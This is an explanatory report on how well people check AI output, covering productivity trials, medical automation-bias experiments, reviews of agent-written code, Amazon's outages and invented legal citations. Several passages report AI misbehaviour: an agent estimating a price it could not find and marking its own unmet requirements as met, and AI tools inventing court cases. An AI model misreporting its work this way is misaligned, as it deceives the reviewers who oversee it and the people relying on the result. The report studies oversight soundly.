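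### How much time AI saves once someone reviews the output

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared AI with professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals took 404 minutes on average, 90 times as long as GPT-5. But an expert took 109 minutes to assess a draft, and experts preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's only 39% of the time. If the expert assesses one draft per task and redoes the task from scratch when the draft isn't good enough, the work goes 1.12 times as fast as it would without AI. Asking for new drafts until one is good enough raises this to 1.39. With the older GPT-4o, trying the AI first made the work slower.

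Assuming that the expert redoes everything is pessimistic, since the graders' most common verdict on GPT-5's losing drafts was that they were acceptable but weaker. Lijo therefore also calculates the speedup if repairs took no time. The expert would still wait 4.5 minutes for the draft and spend 109 minutes reviewing it, so the speedup could not exceed 404 ÷ 113.5, or about 3.6. If the draft also arrived instantly, review time alone would limit the speedup to about 3.7.

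The cap of 3.6 depends heavily on the review time of 109 minutes, which came from graders seeing a task for the first time. Halving that time would raise the cap to 6.8. Lijo's formula also implies that reviewers should spend less time as drafts improve, so the 3.6 cap applies only to organisations that keep reviewing everything at the same depth, as a strict review rule might require.

Review is only one reason why AI can save less time than people expect. At METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. Those tasks took 19% longer, though the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. The developers spent about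 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Without that work, the tasks with AI would still have taken roughly 8% longer, so the developers' own checking explains only part of the slowdown. However, Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, later found a bottleneck in code review at firms using AI agents.

Lijo's re-analysis shows that little can be concluded from the trial. The 19% figure is for a typical task, while total hours rose by 24%. No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

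The trial used tools from early 2025, and METR's later results are more favourable to AI. In a follow-up experiment, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new ones. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the real savings were probably larger because many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. In a METR (2026) survey, 349 technical workers reported a median speedup of 3 times but only a 1.4 to 2 times gain in the value of their work. METR suspects these self-reports are too high.

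METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Their task was to make a training script run faster, and checking its speed only requires timing it. We should expect smaller gains from a newer model on tasks where checking is slow.

### Where the formula breaks down

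Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one error, that repairs always succeed and that reviewers decide in advance how long to look. If reviewers instead stop as soon as they find something, checked work gets slightly worse as the AI improves. The share of drafts that go out with an error rises from 0.60% when the AI's error rate is 30% to 0.77% when it is 10% and 0.84% when it is 2%. With other detection curves, the logarithmic rule fails and the share of errors that escape does not stay constant. The conclusion about over-trust is more reliable, since over-trust never made work slower or reduced its errors in 12 simulated comparisons with other curves.

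The most doubtful assumption is that a reviewer who looks long enough will find any error. Perhaps a fifth of errors are omissions that nobody would notice from reading the draft. If so, 285 errors would go undetected each day with the 10% system at the company above. With the 1% system, checking would no longer be worth its cost and 100 errors would go undetected, so better AI would greatly reduce the number of undetected errors after all.

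But better AI may also make subtler errors. If k is 10 minutes for the 1% system, the threshold rises to 1.7%, so checking is again not worthwhile. Then 100 errors go uncaught, slightly more than the 85 from the 10% system, whose mistakes are obvious. Nobody has yet tested whether the share of errors that go uncaught stays constant as AI improves.

The cost of an error that checking misses is also uncertain, and varies widely. Graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts in GDPval as catastrophic, which includes wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. A company that bases its checking on the average cost will spend too much time on harmless drafts and too little on dangerous ones.

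### Workers who can choose whether to use AI

Lijo assumes that the reviewer always starts with an AI draft and considers the full loss from errors. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) drop both assumptions in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. The worker chooses the option that is best for them, but the employer has more at stake and cares less about the worker's effort.

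As a result, better AI can lower the success rate. In an example based on the paper's illustrative numbers, a worker who is bad at spotting AI errors succeeds 75% of the time by hand. Doing the task takes 1 unit of effort, and success is worth 14 units more than failure. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, delegating without checking saves 1 unit of effort but loses 1.4 units through extra failures, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, the loss shrinks to 0.7 units, so the worker delegates and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

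The worker in this example is perfectly rational and knows exactly how good the AI is. Overestimating the AI makes such losses more common. The worker also switches abruptly from never delegating to always delegating after a small improvement. Huang and colleagues show that the switch becomes gradual if relying more heavily on AI has a growing downside for the worker, but some workers still delegate too much.

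The paper uses records from a radiology experiment to illustrate how data could feed into the model. Working alone, one clinician diagnosed 17 of 38 cases entirely correctly. With AI, the clinician got 15 right and spent about a third less time on each case. The AI alone got 14 right. The two-case difference between the clinician's results with and without AI is too small to prove anything.

Employers could respond by paying workers to check AI output. In the model, this leads more workers to check and reduces the number whose work gets worse with AI. But the employer has to observe how much effort workers put into checking, and a reviewer who leaves a draft open for 12 minutes without reading it can look the same as one who has checked every figure.

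## Experiments on people who review AI output

Researchers can measure how well people check AI work more easily than employers can, because in an experiment they know which outputs are wrong and sometimes plant the errors themselves. They can count the errors that reviewers catch and the correct outputs that reviewers reject, then compare the accuracy of the final decisions with that of the AI alone. Many of these experiments involve doctors, whose answers can often be checked against a known diagnosis.

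### Early results

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists a series of mammograms, each with a rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the ratings came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them, and 12 of the 40 in the main test were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the supplied rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the most experienced.

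These figures compare cases with right and wrong suggestions. They do not show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged without a suggestion, though such errors seem very unlikely to explain a drop of 60 percentage points.

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and physicians using conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists this trial alongside two from 2025 that also measured physicians, physicians with AI, and AI alone.

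| Task | Physicians in the trial | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, 2024 | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Listing possible diagnoses, 2025 | 20 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Deciding on treatment and next steps, 2025 | 92 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between physicians and AI disappeared when physicians could use the AI. That share varies too much for a single figure to describe how doctors perform when working with a system that outperforms them. Having access to a chatbot also differs from reviewing its finished answer, since a physician may never ask the question that would produce the right diagnosis.

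Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding standard. All three groups of physicians in the table would fail it because they scored lower than the AI alone even with its help, although they scored higher with AI than without it, if only slightly in one case.

### How often reviewers follow wrong advice

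A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, accounted for this by showing doctors the AI's diagnoses in only some consultations, chosen at random. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, and the AI assistant listened and generated diagnoses in all of them.

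When the AI assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. On these figures, more than two thirds of these shared errors would have happened anyway, because the case misled both the doctor and the AI. The 17-point difference may be due to automation bias, but it was not statistically significant.

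The doctors still did better overall with the assistant. With it, their list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it, and consultations took about 11% longer. But the cases were deliberately difficult, and doctors working without the assistant were not allowed to look anything up. The study's affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

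How a system presents its advice may matter as much as whether it explains that advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed the same 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's single best guess, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

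Step-by-step reasoning improved radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The single guess added 5 points and the list 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Radiologists also followed wrong advice most often with the list. When its top diagnosis was wrong, they adopted it in 63% of cases if the accompanying explanation was correct and in 80% if it was not. The corresponding figures for a single guess were 25% and 31%. With step-by-step reasoning, they followed wrong advice in 30% of cases.

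This is surprising, because a list of alternatives is supposed to stop doctors from settling on one diagnosis too early. The top diagnosis was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases, and in 3 of those the correct diagnosis was further down the list. Perhaps the ranking persuaded people, or the four alternatives made the list look thorough.

It is less clear whether the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors, because those who saw it also received better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a single guess and 65% when it ranked a list. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference. It was not significant when they looked only at cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, but that restriction also removes cases where the format could have made the most difference.

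Training and warnings do not seem to be enough to stop reviewers from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion* cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describe a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level reached without AI. They also cite evidence that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

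### Checking the work of an agent

An AI agent carries out many steps on its own, so a reviewer has far more to check than a diagnosis and its justification. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

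In the first study, participants asked an AI agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

The participants had complained that the record was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the summaries. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart clearly shows that the agent visited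 the right sites in a sensible order, but makes it hard to notice that the agent misread a price on one of them.

For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong. When participants recognised a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a study of this size.

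The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that accuracy was higher with the new one only because they rejected two fewer correct answers. Their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, though with so few people the size of this increase is very uncertain. A display that makes reviewers faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors would be a poor safeguard.

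One likely reason is that the list of requirements relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met was shown with a green tick. Participants tended to check whatever had a clear answer, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed mistakes elsewhere.

### Evidence that reviewers can check quickly

A legal experiment had better results with a tool that sent reviewers to the original documents. When a person is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment for the company that sued. Under California law, court staff must first verify a list of requirements, such as that the documents support the amount owed and that the company sued in time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant for this work with 66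 law students.

The assistant first extracts quotes and tables from the case files. A program looks for each one in the original files and discards any it can't find. After this check, the assistant recommends whether the requirement is satisfied, and the reviewer sees the passages highlighted in the original documents. In a comparison of 204 pairs of case reviews, students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% without it, so they made about half as many mistakes. They also needed 26% less time per requirement.

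The gains were largest where students would otherwise have had to search many pages. Mistakes about the balance owed fell by 62%, and mistakes about the date of the last payment fell by 47%. Tracing how a debt passed from one owner to the next requires more reasoning, and neither the accuracy gain nor the time saved on that task was statistically significant.

Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Of 11 cases with a defect that should have prevented judgment, students caught 8 without the assistant and 9 with it. They improved much more on the 18 cases where the company had asked for too much, catching 11 without the assistant and 17 with it. Of 19 defects in the debtor's address, they caught 13 without the assistant and 12 with it. A court that mainly wants to stop invalid claims should therefore expect a smaller benefit than the overall accuracy figures suggest. The experiment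 had no group that saw recommendations without quotes, so it cannot show how much the quotes contributed.

Quick access to evidence may also explain why AI helps in some kinds of screening. During a colonoscopy, for example, doctors can immediately look at a spot the AI has marked. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial of 685 patients in which such AI raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

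The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening also cut the amount of human reading. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, did 44% less reading and gave false alarms to no larger share of healthy women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. The trial shows that a well-designed combination of AI and radiologists can detect more cancers with less human reading, though it did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

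However, a mark on a screen only draws attention to what the AI has found. *Augmentation or erosion* also reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI had missed a cancer.

### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced the results of a study in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

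The test imitates the way a diagnosis develops. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, explains that the doctor or AI decides which questions to ask and which tests to order. A separate language model that holds the case file reveals the answers. The earlier version of the study did not let physicians consult references, and Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that this removed resources doctors normally rely on. The objection was partly right. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians in the new study scored only 22% without references, but references closed less than a quarter of the gap to the AI.

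The study did not ask physicians to review MAI-DxO's diagnoses. Its figures can nevertheless show what such a reviewer would have to achieve. In 100 of the very hard cases, the AI is wrong in 17. A reviewer who corrects some of these adds right diagnoses, but loses others by rejecting some of the 83 that were already right. Overrides improve accuracy only if:

share of AI errors corrected > (AI accuracy ÷ AI error rate) × share of right answers spoiled

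Here the ratio of right to wrong AI answers is 83 ÷ 17, or about 4.9. A physician who corrects a third of the AI's errors adds nearly 6 right diagnoses per 100 cases, but wrongly rejecting 7% of the AI's right answers would cancel that gain. For an AI that is right 99% of the time, the ratio is 99, so reviewers would have to be extremely selective about which answers they change.

Physicians who preferred their own diagnosis whenever they disagreed with the AI would introduce far more errors than they corrected. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would be right in about 6 of the 17 cases it got wrong, but wrong in 53 of the 83 it got right. They would probably correct fewer than 6, because cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for physicians too.

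A disagreement is therefore weak evidence that this AI is wrong. A useful override needs a more specific reason, such as an examination finding that never reached the system or a test result that belongs to another patient. In the simulation, physicians have no such advantage because they and the AI get their information from the same case file, but in a hospital the doctor can see and touch the patient. The AI's lead over physicians may also be smaller on real cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study that used real records from a Boston emergency department. According to the figures in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, OpenAI's o1 model gave an exact or near diagnosis at triage in 67.1% of 76 cases, and physicians in 55.3%. At o1's level of accuracy, overrides improve accuracy if the share of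 the AI's errors they correct is at least slightly more than twice the share of its right answers they spoil.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. In NOHARM, a test of 31 language models on real requests from primary care doctors to specialists, models gave recommendations that could cause severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Stopping one fatal prescription may justify several needless delays. Reviewers can also take less drastic steps than replacing the AI's answer, such as ordering one more test before treatment starts.

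Reviewers can sometimes improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are. Unaided law students were less accurate than the default judgment assistant on all seven requirements. Students using it scored one to three points higher than the assistant alone on six of them, but the differences were not statistically significant. The physicians in the three trials described above never matched the AI. A student who doubts the assistant can check whether the date is in the file, while a physician who doubts a diagnosis often has nothing comparable to look up and must weigh one judgement against another.

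### An independent judgement and a reason to look

One way to reduce automation bias is to have reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer. Liu and colleagues describe DEFT-AI, a framework for training doctors in which trainees state their own reasoning first. This makes it harder for reviewers to mistake the AI's conclusion for their own. It also produces a record that an employer can use to check whether reviewers who changed their minds were usually right to do so.

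The agent studies suggest why judging first might help. One participant complained that citations forced reviewers to think along the agent's path, and said "We can only validate by the path they go through". Another compared the agent's approach with what they would have done and investigated the differences. But none of the experiments in this section randomly assigned some reviewers to judge first, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

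Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's output can also take a long time. A radiologist can form an opinion of an image quickly, but the average professional task in GDPval took almost seven hours, and a reviewer who first did it independently would use up all the time the AI saved. For long tasks, a reviewer could instead write down what a correct answer must contain before opening the draft, which might also help them catch omissions.

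Reviewers also need a reason to check. In the first agent study, several participants doubted what the agent was doing but chose not to check. One noticed that it was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. In the third study, some said they would check less thoroughly in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. It seems plausible that people look harder when a mistake has visible consequences for someone, but the evidence here is participants' remarks rather than an experiment that varied the stakes.

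### What changes outside the experiment

The default judgment study comes closest to testing oversight that the law requires, because real court staff must verify the same requirements. The students, though, had no legal responsibility for the outcome. They also had ten minutes per case and a checklist, while attorneys at the Los Angeles court average about four minutes and have no standard checklist. Unaided students rejected 73% of cases with a defect that should have prevented judgment. In a sample of 92 requests, six had such a defect and the court rejected none of them. Part of the difference may reflect the students' readiness to reject any case, but good results in an experiment do not guarantee good review at work.

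Errors are also much more common in experiments than they are likely to be in a good system's output. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in their study wrong, and half the answers in the third agent study were wrong. Reviewers at work may see dozens of correct outputs between errors. Suppose one filing in 100 had a fatal defect and reviewers performed like the students with the assistant, catching 82% of the defective filings and wrongly rejecting 9% of the valid ones. More than nine in ten of their rejections would then be mistakes. Reviewers who keep hearing that their objections were unfounded may well stop objecting, and an experiment lasting a few hours cannot show this effect.

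Other differences favour human reviewers. At work they can ask colleagues, learn how a system tends to fail and see how earlier decisions turned out. Most of these studies also used older models, such as GPT-4. Newer systems make fewer errors, so accepting their advice does less harm, but reviewers have fewer chances to improve on it.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. This will show how the system performs outside a simulation. To find out what physician review adds, the hospital would also need a group of physicians who see the system's diagnosis and can overrule it.

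## What happens to review in software, courts and research

People in an experiment review AI output because the researchers ask them to, but people at work can postpone the review, rush it or skip it. The records of software projects, courts and scientific conferences show some of the results. Work may go unchecked for lack of capacity, because no qualified person has the time, or for lack of incentive, because checking would take somebody an hour while most of the damage from an error would fall on others. Hiring reviewers helps with a lack of capacity, but if the new reviewers have no incentive to check, they may skip it too, and a penalty or a demanding customer would achieve more.

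### Who reviews code written by agents

Software projects keep the most detailed records. On GitHub, a website that hosts code, a programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request, which others can review before someone merges it into the project. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular public projects. It found no recorded review for 61.4%. AI agents were the only reviewers of another 22.7%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

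Programmers leave much code unreviewed, whether a machine or a colleague wrote it. In the projects where Duma and colleagues had pull requests from both agents and people, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the 9,616 that agents wrote and 30.8% of the 5,574 that people wrote. These figures imply that people reviewed only about 10% of the agents' pull requests in all the other projects. The low overall number therefore mostly reflects which projects the agents work in.

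About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written ones. Excluding those instructions and commands to other automatic tools, people wrote about 0.74 comments per human-written pull request and 0.43 per agent-written one. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks", so they don't measure how carefully anyone read the code.

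Duma and colleagues would count a change as unreviewed even if a maintainer, someone who looks after a project, studied it, found nothing wrong and merged it without commenting. They also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked merged code changes in 2,860 public projects through February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes were merged without human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the roughly 14% for human-written changes. A minority of projects accounted for most of the unreviewed merges. In the typical project, the unreviewed share was close to zero in every month for both agent-written and human-written changes.

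The share of agents' changes merged without review was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For human-written changes, it stayed between 8% and 14%. A faulty test rarely breaks a product directly, so maintainers short of time may reasonably have been saving their attention for riskier changes. But a test that passes when it shouldn't can hide faults in later changes.

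If a shortage of reviewers had caused the unreviewed merges of 2025, the share should have grown as agents became more common. Instead it shrank by three quarters in under a year. In public projects, then, people could find time to look at agents' work once they chose to. But who looked, and how closely, is another matter. Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in each review:

| Who took part in the review | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
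|---|---|---|
| No person | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

These averages cover the whole period and count every project equally, so the first row is higher than the figures for early 2026.

In the table, the share of agent-written changes with an independent reviewer depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the person who started it is an independent reviewer, and the share is 65.5%, compared with 48% for human-written changes. If the agent is only a tool, that person was checking their own work, and the share drops to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The person who started the agent knows what the change was for, which helps them spot a wrong result, but they also want the task finished.

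More changes can get a human reviewer even as each reviewer looks less closely. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which the same reviewers' oversight weakened over time, as they approved more and commented less.

### Longer waits or faster merging?

Companies that sell tools for managing software teams report that AI has slowed code review. *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down* (Pearson, 2026) uses data from one such company, LinearB. AI-generated pull requests waited more than 16 hours on average before a reviewer started, compared with about 3.3 hours for unassisted ones. Another vendor's report, Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), compares each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use. The median time in review was more than five times as long in the highest-use quarters.

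Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged agents' changes faster than human-written ones in every month of the study. The median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, when the median for human-written changes was about eight hours.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies timed different things. Agarwal and colleagues timed only merged changes. LinearB timed the wait for a reviewer, and the teams in its data merged 32.7% of AI-generated pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84.5% of unassisted ones. Slow and abandoned work can therefore lengthen LinearB's average without entering the academic figures.

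A few long waits also raise the average but not the median. Suppose an agent opens ten pull requests. The person who started the agent merges six after 20 minutes, and the other four wait 40 hours for a colleague. The average wait is about 16 hours, and the median is 20 minutes.

In a public project, the person who starts an agent can often merge its work alone, whereas many companies require a colleague's approval. Even among public projects, results vary between agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that popular Python projects merged 90% of the closed pull requests from OpenAI's Codex but only 38% of those from Devin, an agent made by Cognition.

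Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in Faros's data, so its figures describe developers who write code with AI's help and do not compare agents with people. These developers' average pull request grew by 51%, which by itself gives reviewers more to read.

Both vendors sell products for the problems they describe, and Faros reports only the measures that had a statistically significant link with AI use. Some of its figures are also hard to reconcile. Incidents per merged pull request rose by 242.7% and monthly incidents by 57.9%. A team with both increases would be merging fewer than half as many pull requests as before, yet Faros reports that developers merged 16.2% more. The figures may come from different groups of teams, in which case they don't together describe a typical team.

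The long waits are only partly evidence that companies have too few reviewers. A general shortage would also delay human-written work, but reviewers at LinearB's customers started on that within a few hours and put off the AI-generated work. Pearson suggests that they don't know whom to ask about the code, and feel less urgency when no colleague is waiting to ship it. Once they started, they finished AI-generated pull requests faster than human-written ones, in about 194 minutes instead of 252. Pearson takes this as a sign of shallow review. Since teams merged so few of these pull requests, reviewers may also have spent little time on work they could see they would reject.

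Faros offers better evidence of a shortage of review capacity. As AI use grew, pull requests waited longer for a first review, and the number merged without any human or automated review rose by 31.3%. The software firm imagined at the start would show the same pattern if its managers queued some changes for review and released others unread.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving AI-written code. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written pull request, while 19.4% would block a human-written one. Respondents may overstate how strict they are, but their answers fit the low merge rate in LinearB's data better than the view that reviewers approve everything.

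A second paper on the survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), found that respondents rarely objected to AI as such. They wanted a person who could explain the change, had tested it and would maintain it later. A contributor who does none of this can produce a change in minutes and leave the checking to maintainers, many of them volunteers. Maintainers then have too little capacity for review because contributors have no incentive to check their own work. Some projects have responded with rules. A study cited in the paper found AI policies at 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

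### Do more faults get through?

The evidence on faults in merged code is mixed. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged changes by agents with 2,275 by people. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

This comparison is reassuring about how these projects used agents in 2025. The projects mostly gave agents repetitive, clearly defined tasks, and maintainers had already rejected some of the worst work. The comparison does not show what would happen if agents took on harder tasks or if nobody reviewed their work.

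Faros reports 28.7% more bugs per pull request when AI use was high. But pull requests were also 51.3% larger, so if both averages describe similar teams, bugs per changed line fell by about 15%. Faros leaves open whether larger pull requests explain most of the deterioration. Bugs per developer still rose by 54%.

### The dispute over Amazon's outages

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents within a week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. Newspapers and Amazon disagree about AI's role in the incidents and about what Amazon did next.

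The Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon briefing described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the newspaper's claim that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and the later one no longer mentioned AI. It also cites internal documents obtained by CNBC, in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

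Amazon rejects much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that it introduced no new approval requirement for engineers who use AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that Amazon specifically denied the rule about senior engineers.

The approval rule is therefore not evidence that a large company made its senior staff the bottleneck for AI-written code. The accounts are still partly compatible, since Amazon could have slowed down all changes to critical systems, as the CNBC documents suggest, without a special rule for AI.

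Amazon's own account includes a different verification failure, in which an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems allowed one user's error to have a broader impact than it should have. Both descriptions can be true, since the advice started the failure and a missing safeguard made it large. A rule about reviewing AI-written code would not have caught the mistake, because the AI had written no code. To catch it, the engineer would have had to trace the advice to the wiki page and notice that the page was out of date.

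Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October. The cuts may have left too few people to check things, though neither side has offered evidence of this.

### Invented citations in court

Checking that a court case exists takes a few minutes, but lawyers and people representing themselves still file documents that cite cases an AI made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, generally includes a court decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The total was 149 in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It was 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), and 2,334 in late November, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

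A running total can only rise, so it doesn't show the recent trend. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. The latest figures will probably grow as he finds more decisions. The quarterly counts and the 690 cases known in December add up to 2,080, about 250 short of the running total, so the remaining entries appear to be older cases that he added later.

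Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, courts see fewer invented cases because AI invents fewer, and lawyers may be checking no more than before. Fear of sanctions could also have contributed, and the counts cannot show how much each factor mattered.

Court filings could cite fewer invented cases and still misstate the law just as often. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes Leiske v. Kidd, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware. The defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI and not verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. The new brief dropped the quotation marks but still described the cases wrongly.

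A search of the judgment can reveal an invented quotation, because the words do not appear there. Somebody has to read and understand a real case to find out whether it supports the claim it is cited for. If AI now invents fewer quotations, the errors that remain will take longer to find and are less likely to end up in a database like Charlotin's.

A lawyer can rely on AI without setting out to use it. In England, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court, and two judges called the explanation for it "unsatisfactory". The Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), said it understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. A rule that applies only to documents drafted with AI might not have made this prosecutor look the case up.

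The reason a document wasn't checked depends on who filed it. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents to people or companies without a lawyer and 18 to lawyers. The rest were mixed or unclear. These figures do not show which group errs more often, since nobody knows how many filings each group writes with AI. But many people without a lawyer plausibly lack the capacity to check a citation, because they may not know that it needs checking, where to find the judgment or how to read it.

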